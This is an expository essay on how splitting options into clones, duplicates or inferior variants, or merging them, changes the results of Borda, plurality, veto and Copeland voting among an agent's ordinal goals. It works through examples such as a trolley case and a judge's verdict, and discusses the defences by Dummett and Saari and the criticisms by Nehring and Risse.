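# How splitting and merging options changes the outcome of ordinal voting among goals

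## Goals that only rank, and how positional rules add them up

An agent often has several goals that disagree about what to do. A traveller may want to arrive early, spend little and pollute little. A person unsure about ethics may give some credence to a theory that forbids all lying and some to a theory that permits helpful lies. If every goal scored each option in the same unit, the agent could weight the scores and add them. But some goals only rank the options. The agent can still combine such goals by treating them as voters and applying social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists, among the field's applications, a single decision maker combining several criteria into one ordering. Many voting rules, however, award points for an option's place in a ranking. The result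 then depends on how many options are listed, and an agent can usually list the same possibilities in more than one way.

### Rankings without distances

A *goal component* is one of the agent's goals. A component is merely ordinal if it ranks the options, perhaps with ties, but contains no information about how much better one option is than another. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, offer Kant's ethics as a plausible example. On Kant's view, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need. But they think it makes no sense to say, even roughly, that the gap between murder and lying is larger or smaller than the gap between lying and failing to help.

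One can still attach numbers to such a ranking by giving better options higher numbers, but any other numbers in the same order represent it equally well. The choice between them is arbitrary, yet it can change which option has the highest expected value. To calculate expected value, the agent multiplies each option's value under each component by that component's weight and adds up the products. Suppose that a component with 60% of the weight ranks x above y above z, and a component with 40% ranks y above z above x. With the numbers 3, 2 and 1 for both rankings, x comes to 2.2 and y to 2.4, so y wins. If the larger component's ranking is instead written as 10, 2 and 1, x comes to 6.4 and y stays at 2.4, so x wins even though neither component's ranking has changed.

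Some theories do supply distances through their treatment of risk. On one form of utilitarianism, saving one person for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of saving two people or nobody, so the step from saving nobody to saving one is as large as the step from one to two. This method fails for a theory that does not rank gambles, or that ranks them in a way that violates the axioms of expected utility. MacAskill and colleagues think Kant's ethics violates at least the axiom of continuity, which requires that for any act ranked between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as choiceworthy as the middle act.

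Moral theories can also lack a common unit for measuring what is at stake. Killing one person to save fifty is wrong under a theory of rights, and refusing to is wrong under utilitarianism, but neither theory provides a way to compare how much is at stake under each. Several philosophers thought these problems ruled out any compromise between theories. Edward Gracely, for instance, concluded that one should follow only the theory most likely to be right.

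### Goals as voters

Against this, MacAskill pointed out in his doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), that voting theory already deals with the same lack of information. Ranked ballots don't show how strongly a voter prefers one candidate to another, and nobody can compare strength of preference between voters. So he treated moral theories as voters and gave each a share of the vote equal to the agent's credence in it. For an agent that is not in doubt but has several goals, the share can instead represent how much each goal matters, and the arithmetic is the same. In both cases, this share is the component's *weight*, and the weights sum to 1, or 100%.

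Human voters can vote strategically, misreporting their preferences to get a better result. This problem does not arise for MacAskill's decision maker, who knows how each theory ranks the options. But the decision maker can still vary the *menu*, the list of options to which they apply the voting rule.

A *positional rule*, also called a *scoring rule*, gives each option points for its place in each component's ranking, multiplies the points by the component's weight, and adds up the results across components. The simplest is *plurality*, which gives one point for first place and none for any other. When options tie for first, the formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives none of them the point, while another common convention divides it among them.

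The *Borda count*, named after the eighteenth-century French scholar Jean-Charles de Borda, uses the whole ranking. In the textbook form, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, the last of n options gets 0 points, the next gets 1, and so on up to n − 1 for the first. MacAskill uses a version that handles ties better. For each component, an option gets the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, multiplied by the component's weight. The sum over all components is the option's *Borda score*, and the option with the highest score wins.

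Without ties, the two versions always produce the same order, because the second score is twice the first minus a constant. With ties, the orders can differ. The subtraction is there to treat components fairly. If one simply counted the options below, a component that strictly ranks three options would give 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 points in total, while a component with two options tied at the top would give only 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, losing influence merely because it is indifferent between them. With the subtraction, every component's points sum to zero.

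### A worked case, and a second route to the score

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the rules with a judge who is confident that a murder defendant is innocent, while a crowd outside threatens to riot unless she convicts. She can convict (A), call a retrial (B) or acquit (C). A version of utilitarianism has 35% of her credence and ranks A above B above C. Common-sense morality has 34% and ranks B above C above A. A theory of duties has the remaining 31% and ranks C above B above A.

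A wins under plurality with 35% of the weight, although the other 65% puts it last. An option's Borda score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, so first place scores +2, the middle 0 and last −2. In percentage points, A scores 35 × 2 − 34 × 2 − 31 × 2 = −60. B scores 34 × 2 = 68, since the other two components put it in the middle. C scores 31 × 2 − 35 × 2 = −8. B, the retrial, therefore wins, which MacAskill and colleagues regard as the intuitively right result because B is first or second on every theory the judge takes seriously.

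Comparing the options two at a time gives the same scores. The *margin* of x over y is the total weight of the components that prefer x to y minus the total weight of those that prefer y to x. Only utilitarianism prefers A to B, so the margin of A over B is 35 − 65 = −30. The table gives all the margins, and each row adds up to that option's Borda score.

| Option | Margin over A | Margin over B | Margin over C | Borda score |
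|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (guilty) | – | −30 | −30 | −60 |
| B (retrial) | +30 | – | +38 | +68 |
| C (innocent) | +30 | −38 | – | −8 |

This is no accident of the example. Write wᵢ for the weight of component i, and let sᵢ(x, y) be +1 if the component ranks x above y, −1 if it ranks x below y, and 0 if it is indifferent. The number of options below x minus the number above x is then the sum of sᵢ(x, y) over every other option y, and so

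Borda score of x = Σᵢ wᵢ Σᵧ sᵢ(x, y) = Σᵧ Σᵢ wᵢ sᵢ(x, y) = Σᵧ margin of x over y.

The middle step only changes the order of addition. An option's Borda score is the sum of its margins over every other option on the menu.

The identity also shows why the menu matters. Each margin depends only on the two options being compared, but the menu determines which margins are added up. A new option adds one term to the score of every existing option, and since these terms need not be equal, the order of the existing options can change. Even when the menu stays fixed, the ranking of two options can depend on where voters place the others. In a fifteen-voter example from the encyclopedia's entry on social choice, z beats x by 52 points to 51. One voter then moves the other two options in her ranking, and x beats z by 52 to 51, though no voter has changed their ranking of x relative to z. Economists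 call this a failure of the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

Plurality ignores everything below first place, which is why it leads the judge to convict an innocent man. The main alternatives to positional rules always elect an option with a positive margin over every other, if there is one. The retrial is such an option, so these rules also get the judge's case right. MacAskill and colleagues reject them because of a theorem by Hervé Moulin, which shows that under any such rule, becoming more confident in a theory can lead an agent to an option that the theory ranks lower. Positional rules never have this effect. Among them, only Borda declares a complete tie whenever every margin is zero.

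That last property is disputable. If half the weight ranks A above B above C and the other half ranks them in reverse, Borda scores all three equally, yet one might well prefer B as the safe middle. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this preference is a form of risk aversion, which their default rule leaves out elsewhere too. Voting theorists remain divided. The encyclopedia's entry on voting methods names Donald Saari and Michael Dummett among those who would elect the Borda winner, and Mathias Risse and Steven Brams among those who would elect the option that wins every pairwise contest.

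### Kinds of variant

An agent *splits* an option when it replaces one entry on the menu with several variants of it, and *merges* options when it does the reverse. For example, a commuter has two goals, to arrive early and to spend little, and can go by bus or by taxi. Some buses are red and some are blue, but they have the same fare and speed. She can write her menu as "bus, taxi" or as "red bus, blue bus, taxi".

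Neither of her goals concerns colour, so every component is indifferent between the two buses, which makes them *exact duplicates*. A plan that she can carry out equally well with her left or right hand also splits into exact duplicates. The philosopher Graham Oddie put a similar case to MacAskill as an objection to the Borda count. In his case, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley by flicking a switch left or right.

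An *inferior variant* is a version of an option that every component ranks just below the original. The commuter could walk back one stop and board the same bus there, and would then arrive a little later and pay a slightly higher fare. She has no reason to do this, but she can still list it as an option.

Both kinds fall under the wider notion of a *clone set* from voting theory, which is a group of options such that no component ranks an outside option between any two of them. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, used this notion to define *independence of clones*, the requirement that adding or removing members of a clone set should never change whether an outside option wins, or whether some member of the set wins.

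Options can be clones without resembling each other. A bicycle and a kayak form a clone set if each of the commuter's goals ranks them next to each other. *Near-duplicates*, options that are very similar by some measure of distance, may not be clones. For example, if a train arrives between two buses that are ten minutes apart, the goal of arriving early ranks the train between them, so the buses aren't clones.

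It is also impossible to tell from the rankings alone which option is a variant of which. Electowiki's *Independence of clone alternatives* gives the smallest example, in which one voter ranks A above B above C and another ranks C above B above A. Here A and B form a clone set, and so do B and C. Somebody could have split A into A and B, or C into B and C, and the two ballots fit either case.

A menu can also grow in two ways. *Redescription* lists the same possibilities differently, while *expansion* adds new ones. If buses of both colours were already running and the commuter starts to list them separately, she has redescribed her choice. If the company had only red buses and now adds blue ones, her choice has expanded. Similarly, listing the plan she can carry out with either hand as two options, one for each hand, is redescription if both hands were free from the start, and expansion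 if her left arm has just come out of plaster. The menus may match word for word in the two cases, and a Borda count over them gives identical scores.

### The missing count

An agent must count options to compute a Borda score, so it needs an *individuation*, a way of deciding what counts as one option and what counts as two. The usual definitions of an option do not provide one. In MacAskill's thesis, an option is a proposition that the decision maker can make true at a given time, and the options on a menu must exclude one another and together cover everything she can do. "Bus, taxi", "red bus, blue bus, taxi", and a menu that also distinguishes the seats all meet these conditions.

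The goals do not settle how many options there are either. If a goal only ranks options, its indifference between a red bus and a blue one could mean that they are two options of equal merit or one option under two names. An agent whose goals had values in a common unit could leave this question open, because the expected value of the taxi does not depend on how many buses there are. But a positional rule's scores depend on the number of options, which the rankings do not fix.

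Proposals differ on how to count the options. It may be right to count every variant separately, because the number of variants may itself be information. MacAskill and colleagues instead give each option a size, which they call a *measure*, and when the agent splits an option, its parts share that size. The options' weights might also come from the components' own preferences, or from similarity, so that an option counts for less when others on the menu are close to it. Another approach, based on Tideman's criterion, is to avoid counting altogether and use a voting rule whose results clones cannot change. Two further questions are whether any of these approaches gives a single correct count, and whether a correct count would restrain an agent that writes its own menu.

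## How splitting and merging options changes the scores

The choice of how to count options matters only as far as the count can change the result. For the Borda count, one can calculate this effect exactly. An option's score is the sum of its margins over the other options. When an agent splits an option into clones, each rival's margin over that option is counted once per clone, so the change in the rival's score depends on the number of clones. Each clone's score also includes its margins over the other clones, which depend on how the components rank the clones among themselves.

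### Exact duplicates

Suppose that an agent replaces an option x by k exact duplicates. Every component is indifferent between the copies, so the margins among them are zero. Against outside options, each copy has the same margins that x had. Each copy therefore keeps x's old score. Any other option y used to collect its margin over x once and now collects it k times, so

change in y's score = (k − 1) × margin of y over x.

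One option beats another if its margin over the other is positive. Splitting x into duplicates lowers y's score if x beats y, because y's margin over x is negative, and raises y's score if y beats x. Splitting therefore helps x only against the options it beats, and harms x against the options that beat it.

Oddie's trolley case shows the harm. In MacAskill and colleagues' version, Sophie sees a runaway train heading for five workers. She can do nothing (A), flick a switch that sends the train towards one worker on another track (B), or push a large man in front of the train to stop it (C). She has 40% credence in utilitarianism, which ranks B above C above A; 30% in a simple Kantian theory, which ranks A first and ties B and C below it; and 30% in a more sophisticated Kantian theory, which ranks A above B above C.

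Doing nothing (A) beats each of the other options by 60 to 40, a margin of 20. Flicking the switch (B) beats pushing the man (C) by a margin of 70, since two of the theories rank B above C and the simple Kantian theory ranks them equally. A's score is then 20 + 20 = 40, B's is −20 + 70 = 50, and C's is −20 − 70 = −90, so Sophie should flick the switch.

Now suppose that Sophie can flick the switch to the left or to the right, and lists these as two options. A's margin over B counts twice, which raises A's score to 60. Both versions of B stay at 50, and C falls to −160. A wins, so Sophie should do nothing and let the five workers die, although the only change is that the switch moves in two directions. MacAskill and colleagues find this bizarre. If Sophie merges the two versions of B again, the original scores return and B wins.

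The same margins give the result for any other way of splitting her three options. Two further menus are worth working out.

| Menu | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 | 50 | −90 | B |
| B split in two | 60 | 50 | −160 | A |
| A split in two | 40 | 30 | −110 | A |
| B and C both split in two | 80 | 120 | −160 | B |

In the third row, Sophie distinguishes two ways of doing nothing, such as watching the train and looking away. This does not raise A's score, but it lowers B's, because B now loses to A twice. In the last row, she also notices that she could push the man with either hand. Nobody would choose to push him on any of these menus, yet splitting that option gives B, the switch, the highest score again, because B has a much larger margin over C than A has.

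As the number of copies grows, the winner can change more than once. Suppose a traveller can go by train, plane or bus. Goals with 45% of the weight rank train above plane above bus, 25% rank plane above bus above train, 15% rank bus above train above plane, and 15% rank bus above plane above train. The train then beats the plane by a margin of 20, the plane beats the bus by 40, and the bus beats the train by 10. She can split the train option by listing each carriage separately.

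| Carriages listed | Train (each) | Plane | Bus | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | −30 | plane |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | −20 | train |
| 4 | 10 | −40 | 0 | train |
| 6 | 10 | −80 | 20 | bus |

Two carriages are enough for the train to overtake the plane, which it beats head to head. But the bus beats the train, so each further carriage adds 10 to the bus's score, and with six carriages the bus wins. An agent that wants the train to win must therefore list at least two carriages but fewer than six.

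Exact duplicates cannot change the winner when there are only two distinct options, because every copy of the option that beats the other has a positive score and every copy of the other has a negative one. On larger menus, duplicates can never make an option win if it loses to every other option, as pushing the man does in Sophie's case. Such an option has a negative margin against each rival, so its score is negative however often its rivals appear. The scores of all the options on a menu always sum to zero, so some other option must have a positive score.

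More generally, adding duplicates never lets an option catch up with one that dominates it in the sense that Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, calls ordinal dominance. One option ordinally dominates another if it has the larger margin over every option on the menu, counting an option's margin over itself as zero. Each duplicate therefore adds more to the dominating option's score than to the other's. In Sophie's case, neither A nor B dominates the other, because A beats B but B does better against C. The number of copies of each option therefore determines how much weight each of these comparisons gets.

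### Inferior variants

Inferior variants are far more powerful, because they give the original option something new to beat. Suppose that an agent adds a version of x that every component ranks just below x. The margin of x over this variant is 1, the largest possible, so x's score rises by 1. Another option y also gains a margin over the variant, but a smaller one if any component prefers x to y. A component that ranks x above y also ranks the variant above y, and every other component ranks the variant below y. If w is the weight that prefers x to y, then y's margin over the variant is (1 − w) − w, or 1 − 2w. The gain of x relative to y is

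1 − (1 − 2w) = 2w.

Adding an inferior variant of x raises x's score relative to y's by twice the total weight of the components that prefer x to y, even if the components that prefer y hold most of the weight.

Nehring considers the simplest case, a choice between two projects a and b in which most people prefer b. He then adds slightly inferior variants of a, such as versions of the same project that throw away a few pennies. Let p be the share that prefers a to b, let everyone else prefer b, and let n be the number of variants. The score of a is its margin over b plus 1 for each variant:

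score of a = (2p − 1) + n.

The score of b is its margin over a, collected once from a itself and once from each variant:

score of b = (n + 1)(1 − 2p).

Setting the first greater than the second and simplifying gives p(n + 2) > 1, so a wins once n + 2 exceeds 1/p. For any nonzero p, however small, a wins if there are enough variants.

For instance, suppose the commuter gives 90% of the weight to arriving early and 10% to spending little. She can take a taxi, which is faster, or a bus, which is cheaper. With only these two options, the taxi scores 80 and the bus −80, in percentage points. She then adds the options of walking back one stop before boarding, walking back two stops, and so on. Each takes longer and costs slightly more than the one before, but still costs less than the taxi. With eight such options, the taxi and the bus from her own stop tie at 720. With nine, the bus scores 820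 and the taxi 800, so the bus wins even though spending little has only 10% of the weight. Listing red and blue buses separately could not make a bus win, because they are exact duplicates and the taxi beats the bus.

Nehring states a slightly stronger condition, that n + 1 be at least 1/p. This guarantees that a wins but sometimes requires one more variant than necessary. For a share of 10%, both conditions require nine variants. For a share of 30%, two are enough, but Nehring's condition requires three. The difference doesn't affect his conclusion that there is no argument for switching to a when the descriptions show that the added options are only wasteful versions of a. His own remedy gives these versions no weight in the score.

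The judge from the previous section faces the same problem with three options. Suppose she adds two more options, convicting the innocent defendant after a pointless delay of ten minutes or of twenty. All three moral theories rank both just below convicting at once.

| Inferior variants of convicting | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −60 | 68 | −8 |
| 1 | 40 | 98 | 22 |
| 2 | 140 | 128 | 52 |

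Adding two inferior variants of conviction is enough to convict him. Because 35% of the weight prefers conviction to a retrial, each variant narrows the original 128-point gap by 70 points. No number of exact duplicates could have had this effect, since conviction loses to both of the other options by 65 to 35.

The variants never win, because every component ranks the original above them, and an agent that adds them does not intend to choose any of them. Since they only need to be worse than the original, they are also easy to produce. Almost any plan has a version that wastes a little time or money, and another that wastes a little more.

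### Cloning that may succeed and cloning that must

In *Cloning in Elections*, Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2014) determined which candidates can be made to win by cloning under several voting rules. In their model, a campaign manager can replace any candidate with a set of clones but does not control how each voter ranks the clones within that set. The result can depend on these rankings, so they distinguish cloning that succeeds for at least one way voters could order the clones from cloning that succeeds for every way. They also consider an intermediate case, in which each voter orders the clones at random, and study the probability that the preferred candidate or one of its clones wins. They count a tie for first place as a win.

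For the Borda count, they prove that cloning can make a losing candidate win if and only if no other candidate is *Pareto superior* to it, meaning that no rival is preferred to it by every voter. If every voter ranks the clones in the same order, the lower clones are inferior variants of the top one. By the calculation just given, the top clone then gains on each rival that at least one voter ranks below it, and enough clones will close any gap. The number needed for each rival is the gap in scores divided by twice the total weight of the voters who prefer the candidate to that rival, rounded up. The total needed is the largest of these numbers.

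If every voter prefers some rival a to the candidate c, however, no cloning can make c win. Clones of a third candidate add at least as much to a's score as to c's, because any voter who ranks c above the third candidate also ranks a above it. Cloning a or c leaves every version of a above every version of c on every ballot. So the Borda count protects only against options that every component agrees are worse than some particular alternative. The judge's menu contains no such option, so cloning could make any of her three verdicts win.

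It is harder to guarantee that cloning succeeds. The order among the copies changes their individual scores but not the total, because one copy's margin over another is cancelled by the second copy's opposite margin over the first. The copies' average score therefore equals the original's score, and at least one copy does no worse than this. Exact duplicates are the least favourable case for an agent that wants some copy to win, because they all stay at the average. A unanimous order is the most favourable, because the top copy gains 1 for each of the other copies.

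Elkind and colleagues use this averaging argument to work out when a manager who clones only the preferred candidate is guaranteed to succeed. With an even number of voters, half can rank the clones in one order and half in reverse, which gives every clone the same score, just as exact duplicates would have. The manager then needs enough clones for the candidate to overtake every rival that is ahead, which is possible only if the candidate beats each of those rivals head to head. But with too many clones, a trailing rival that beats the candidate head to head would overtake it. The traveller's carriages followed the same pattern. If no number of clones meets both conditions, success is not guaranteed.

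Cloning a different candidate can be more reliable than cloning the one the manager wants to win. In an example by Elkind and colleagues, three voters rank a above c above b above d, and one ranks d above c above b above a. Under the textbook form of the Borda count, a wins with 9 points and c comes second with 8. If the manager clones c and the voters order the clones at random, each clone's expected score rises by 2 points per extra clone, while a's score rises by 3, so c falls further behind. But every voter ranks b directly below c, so replacing b with three clones gives c two more points from all four voters, while a gains two from only three of them. This makes c the winner by 16 to 15, however the voters order the clones of b.

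A deliberately worse variant has the same advantage as b. If an agent makes a version of a plan that costs more and takes longer, with no compensating benefit under any component, every component will rank it below the original. A campaign manager would struggle to find a recruit whom every voter considers slightly worse than the candidate, but an agent can check how its own components rank a variant before adding it to the menu. The difference between cloning that may succeed and cloning that is certain to succeed therefore matters much less for an agent choosing among its own plans than for someone trying to influence an election, though finding the cheapest set of clones is computationally hard for some rules and costs.

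### Vote splitting and crowding

Under plurality, by contrast, splitting an option usually harms it, an effect called *vote splitting*. Suppose that components with 60% of the weight rank x first and components with 40% rank y first, so x wins. If the agent splits x into two versions, and components with 35% of the weight prefer one while components with 25% prefer the other, y wins with 40%.

*Obvious Independence of Clones* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2022) gives the 1934 election for governor of Oregon as an example. Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary to Joe Dunne and then ran as an independent. Zimmerman received 95,519 votes and Dunne 86,923, together 61% of the votes cast for the three leading candidates. The Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677. People have also split votes on purpose. Elkind and colleagues quote Tideman's account of running for class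 treasurer at age twelve against a girl named Michelle. He nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

Votes can split differently within an agent than in an electorate, because an agent may have only a few goals. If a single component holds all 60% and prefers one version of x, it gives that version all of its weight and x still wins. Inferior variants have no effect under plurality, because no component ranks them first. Exact duplicates do have an effect, because a component that is indifferent between two versions either divides its point between them or, on the stricter convention, gives it to neither. In the judge's case, conviction wins under plurality with 35%. If she splits conviction into two exact duplicates, each has at most 17.5% and the retrial wins with 34%. If she splits the retrial as well, acquittal wins with 31%.

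Berker and colleagues call plurality "clone-negative" and the Borda count "clone-positive", since clones reduce a candidate's chances under plurality and increase them under Borda. For Borda, this is true of inferior variants but not of clones in general. Sophie's switch would have won as a single option but lost when she listed it as two directions.

Rules that reward more than the first place also cause *crowding*. Under k-approval, each component gives one point to each of its k highest options. Elkind and colleagues imagine a website that asks consumers for their two favourite cameras. 60% rank Sony above Nikon above Kodak, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. With one model per brand, everybody names Nikon, so it wins. If Sony has two similar models, the second crowds Nikon off the Sony customers' lists, so each Sony model gets 60% and Nikon keeps only the 40% from the Kodak customers.

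But adding more copies can turn crowding back into vote splitting. If Sony had four models and its customers spread their two votes evenly among them, each model would get 30%, and Nikon and Kodak would tie ahead of them with 40% each. As with the traveller's train, the best number of copies is somewhere in between.

Under the *veto* rule, an option's score is the total weight of the components that do not rank it last. Conviction gets 35%, acquittal 65%, and the retrial 100%, since no theory ranks it last. If one inferior variant of conviction is added, both theories that had ranked conviction last now rank the variant last, so conviction rises to 100% and ties with the retrial.

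Elkind and colleagues show that cloning under veto can bring any losing option to at least a tie for first place, whatever the order among the clones. Each voter can rank only one option last, so if there are more clones than voters who had ranked the original last, there is at least one clone that no voter ranks last. In an earlier, shorter version, also titled *Cloning in Elections*, Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2010) note that this guarantee covers some clone but not the original, because the voters who ranked the original last can continue to do so. This usually does not matter to an agent. If the copies are equally good ways of carrying out the same plan, the agent only needs one of them to win.

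Non-positional rules can have these problems too. *Copeland's rule* scores an option by the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it, ignoring the size of the margins. If an agent splits x into k versions, every option that beats x gains k − 1 points and every option that x beats loses k − 1. Suppose that A beats B and D, B beats C, C beats A, and the other two contests are ties. A then scores 2 − 1 = 1, B and C score 0, and D scores −1, so A wins. If the agent splits C into two exact duplicates, A loses to both and drops to 0, while B beats both and rises to 1. B now wins, although the agent split only C.

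Copeland's rule limits what cloning can achieve more strictly than the Borda count does. Elkind and colleagues prove that, with an odd number of voters, cloning can make a losing option x win exactly when no rival beats both x and every option that x beats. If such a rival exists, any change that helps x helps the rival at least as much. Otherwise, the manager can make some version of x win no matter how the voters order the clones. In the judge's case, the retrial beats both other verdicts, so under Copeland's rule no cloning could lead her to convict or acquit.

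### Merging unlike plans

Merging exact duplicates undoes a split. Every component was indifferent between the copies, so the merged option takes their place in each ranking. Other clone sets also have a clear place relative to the rest of the menu, because no component ranks an outside option between their members, but merging them can change the winner. In the trolley case, utilitarianism ranks flicking the switch and pushing the man above doing nothing, while both Kantian theories rank them below it. If Sophie merges these two options into "intervene", doing nothing wins by 60 to 40, though with three separate options she should flick the switch.

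Merging is harder when the plans are dissimilar. Suppose Sophie merges doing nothing and pushing the man into one option, "leave the switch alone". The sophisticated Kantian theory ranks doing nothing above using the switch and pushing the man below it, so its ranking of the three acts doesn't determine where the merged option belongs. To vote on such an option, a component must rank *bundles*, sets of plans of which the agent will carry out one.

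A bundle could be treated as the plan the agent would choose from it. A vote within the bundle would pick that plan, which would then face the rest of the menu. But the final result can then depend on which plans the agent merges. In the traveller's case, the train beats the plane, the plane beats the bus, and the bus beats the train, so she can make any of the three win by choosing which pair to merge. If she merges train and plane as "the fast options", the train wins within the bundle and then loses to the bus. If she merges plane and bus, the plane wins within the bundle and then loses to the train. If she merges train and bus as "stay on the ground", the bus wins within the bundle and then loses to the plane.

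Alternatively, the agent might leave open which plan in the bundle it will carry out, and ask each component to rank the bundles themselves. Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg showed in *A Note on the Extension of an Order on a Set to the Power Set* (1984) that this leads to a conflict between two natural conditions:

- Adding a plan that is better than everything in a bundle makes the bundle better, and adding a plan that is worse than everything in it makes the bundle worse.
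- If one bundle is better than another, adding the same new plan to both does not reverse their order.

No complete and consistent ranking of bundles meets both conditions when a component strictly ranks six or more plans. The argument uses six plans, numbered from 1 (the worst) to 6 (the best), and {2, 5} means the bundle of plans 2 and 5.

The two conditions imply that only the best and worst plans in a bundle matter. For example, {2, 5, 6} and {2, 6} must be equally good. Since {6} is better than {5, 6}, adding plan 2 to both shows that {2, 6} is at least as good as {2, 5, 6}. Since {2, 5} is better than {2}, adding plan 6 to both shows that {2, 5, 6} is at least as good as {2, 6}. The same reasoning applies to any larger bundle.

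If plan 3 alone were better than {2, 5}, adding plan 1 to both would make {1, 3} at least as good as {1, 2, 5}, which is equal to {1, 5}. But {1, 5} is equal to {1, 3, 5}, which is better than {1, 3} by the first condition. If {2, 5} were better instead, adding plan 6 to both would make {2, 5, 6}, which is equal to {2, 6}, at least as good as {3, 6}. But {2, 6} is equal to {2, 3, 6}, which is worse than {3, 6}. So {2, 5} and {3} must be equally good. The same argument works with plan 4 in place of plan 3, so {2, 5} and {4} must also be equally good. Plans 3 and 4 would then be equally good, which contradicts the original ranking.

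An agent can avoid the conflict by giving up one of the conditions. For example, a cautious component might compare bundles by their worst plans and use their best plans only to break ties. It would rank {3} above {2, 5}. If the agent adds plan 1 to both bundles, their worst plans tie, so the component compares their best plans and reverses its ranking, violating the second condition. A component might instead compare bundles only by their best plans, but then adding a terrible plan to a bundle would make it no worse, contrary to the first condition. A component could also leave some pairs of bundles unranked, but the Borda count depends on how many options rank above and below each entry.

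If the component assigned a probability to the agent carrying out each plan in a bundle, and could rank the resulting gambles, it could also use that ranking to place the bundle. But an ordinal goal need not rank gambles. An agent that merges unlike plans therefore needs judgements beyond its goals' rankings of the separate plans, and different judgements can put the merged option in different positions.

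## The view that the number of variants is information

A defender of the Borda count can argue that the number of options on a menu is evidence about the agent's goals. On this view, the reversals in the previous section do not look like errors, and the result should change when the menu does, because the longer menu contains evidence that the shorter one lacked.

### Counting the options in between

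If a component ranks x above y, its ranking also shows how many other options come between them. Michael Dummett defended the Borda count on the ground that this number roughly measures the strength of the preference, and does so less crudely as the number of options grows. On this view, the method is meant to let new options alter the outcome. Dummett thought that anyone who calls this a fatal defect is assuming that majority preferences should decide as far as possible.

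The Borda score has this measure built in. If a component has no ties and ranks x above y with k options between them, it gives x a lead of 2(k + 1) points over y. The lead is 2 points when the two are adjacent and 20 when there are nine options between them. Nehring calls such a gap an "imputed strength of preference".

The argument is strongest if we assume that the other options on the menu are a random sample of everything the agent might do. Suppose a component would rank a share p of all those possibilities between x and y. On a menu with m other options, the share ranked between x and y will then equal p on average, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m). If p is 20%, the standard deviation is 20 percentage points with four other options and 4 points with a hundred, so a fuller menu gives a better estimate of p.

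However, p is a proportion of options, not a distance in value. There may be hundreds of ways of behaving that Kant would rank between lying and failing to help, and very few between murder and lying. The count would then treat the step from lying to murder as the smaller of the two. A defender can answer that an agent with only rankings has no reason to think any step between neighbouring options is larger than another, and so should treat them all as equal. Nehring (2023), in *Impartial Ordinalism*, lists this among the arguments for the Borda count but doubts that ignorance can support it. He compares this reasoning to assigning probabilities to events one knows nothing about. The assumption of equal steps also depends on how the agent divides up its options, since adding an option between two neighbours turns one step into two.

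### Saari's defence and Risse's criticism

The mathematician Donald Saari defends the Borda count without relying on strength of preference. He asks which groups of voters balance each other, so that the result should stay the same if they all leave. Two voters with exactly opposite rankings form one such group. Saari's other example has three voters:

- one ranks A above B above C;
- one ranks B above C above A;
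- one ranks C above A above B.

Each option comes first once, second once and last once, so Saari thinks none of them has an advantage. If we accept that removing either kind of group doesn't change the result, the Borda count follows directly.

The traveller's choice between train, plane and bus shows what the second condition does. Her goals include a group of this kind, with 15% of the weight on each of its three rankings. If she removes it, the Borda scores are still 10 for the train, 20 for the plane and −30 for the bus. But the train, which used to lose to the bus by 10, now beats it by 5. The train also beats the plane, so it now wins every pairwise contest.

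The philosopher Mathias Risse based his criticism of Saari on this difference. Within the group of three, every pairwise contest is two to one, so removing the group takes more support from one side than from the other. The removal is neutral only for someone who already thinks voting should measure each option's overall standing, as the Borda count does. Risse prefers the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes, which in the traveller's case puts the train first with or without the group. He considers both methods reasonable and thinks neither side has an argument that should persuade the other.

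Saari also objects that pairwise votes cannot distinguish consistent voters from inconsistent ones. Two voters with opposite rankings and a third with circular preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, produce the same pairwise totals as his group of three. Risse replies that this objection cannot favour the Borda count, because the Borda count does not apply to voters without rankings.

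Risse also warns against rejecting a voting rule because of one strange result without asking whether its defenders have reasons to accept that result. Sensitivity to the menu is one of his examples, and he cites Dummett's defence of it. The warning is fair, but Saari's argument gives no reason to accept this sensitivity, because it is about removing voters while the menu stays fixed. Splitting an option can even change which groups balance. If B becomes two exact duplicates in the group of three, A scores 33, each version of B scores 0 and C scores −33, so A wins what had been a three-way tie. Saari's argument could justify using the Borda count once an agent has a menu, but it can't show that one menu is better than another.

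### Labels and pennies

Whether extra options contain evidence depends partly on what the agent knows about them. Nehring distinguishes two situations in his example of the two projects, where most people prefer *b* but adding inferior variants of *a* makes *a* win. In the first, each variant is visibly *a* with a few pennies thrown away. Anyone who knows how people rank *a* and *b* can predict, at least with high likelihood, where they will rank the variants, so the longer rankings add no evidence.

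In the second situation, whoever combines the rankings knows the options only by their labels. They see project a do better than b against a series of apparently unrelated projects. Nehring allows that this might be a reason, perhaps a slight one, to think better of a.

This keeps part of the information view. It would be wrong to ignore every new option, because a component's ranking of an unfamiliar option can reveal something about the familiar ones. But rankings alone do not show when it does. They are the same in both situations, so the Borda count gives the same answer in both, and if the evidence differs, that answer can be right in at most one.

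Even with labels, the Borda count seems to give the evidence too much weight, because the hundredth unknown project ranked directly below a adds as much to a's lead as the first. Nehring finds it hard to judge intuitively how much stronger the case for a becomes as the variants multiply, but there is reason to think that each new one should add less than the one before. After the first few unknown projects have all landed directly below a in every ranking, one can predict that the next will too. A long run of such projects also suggests that they are versions of a.

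Nehring's 2023 lecture gives a more extreme case. Components with 99% of the weight rank a first, b second and then a hundred other options. The remaining 1% ranks b first, then the hundred others, and a last. The Borda count selects b, because it counts the smaller component's preference for b over a as 101 times as strong as the larger group's preference for a over b. Nehring asks whether this can be plausible on ordinal information alone.

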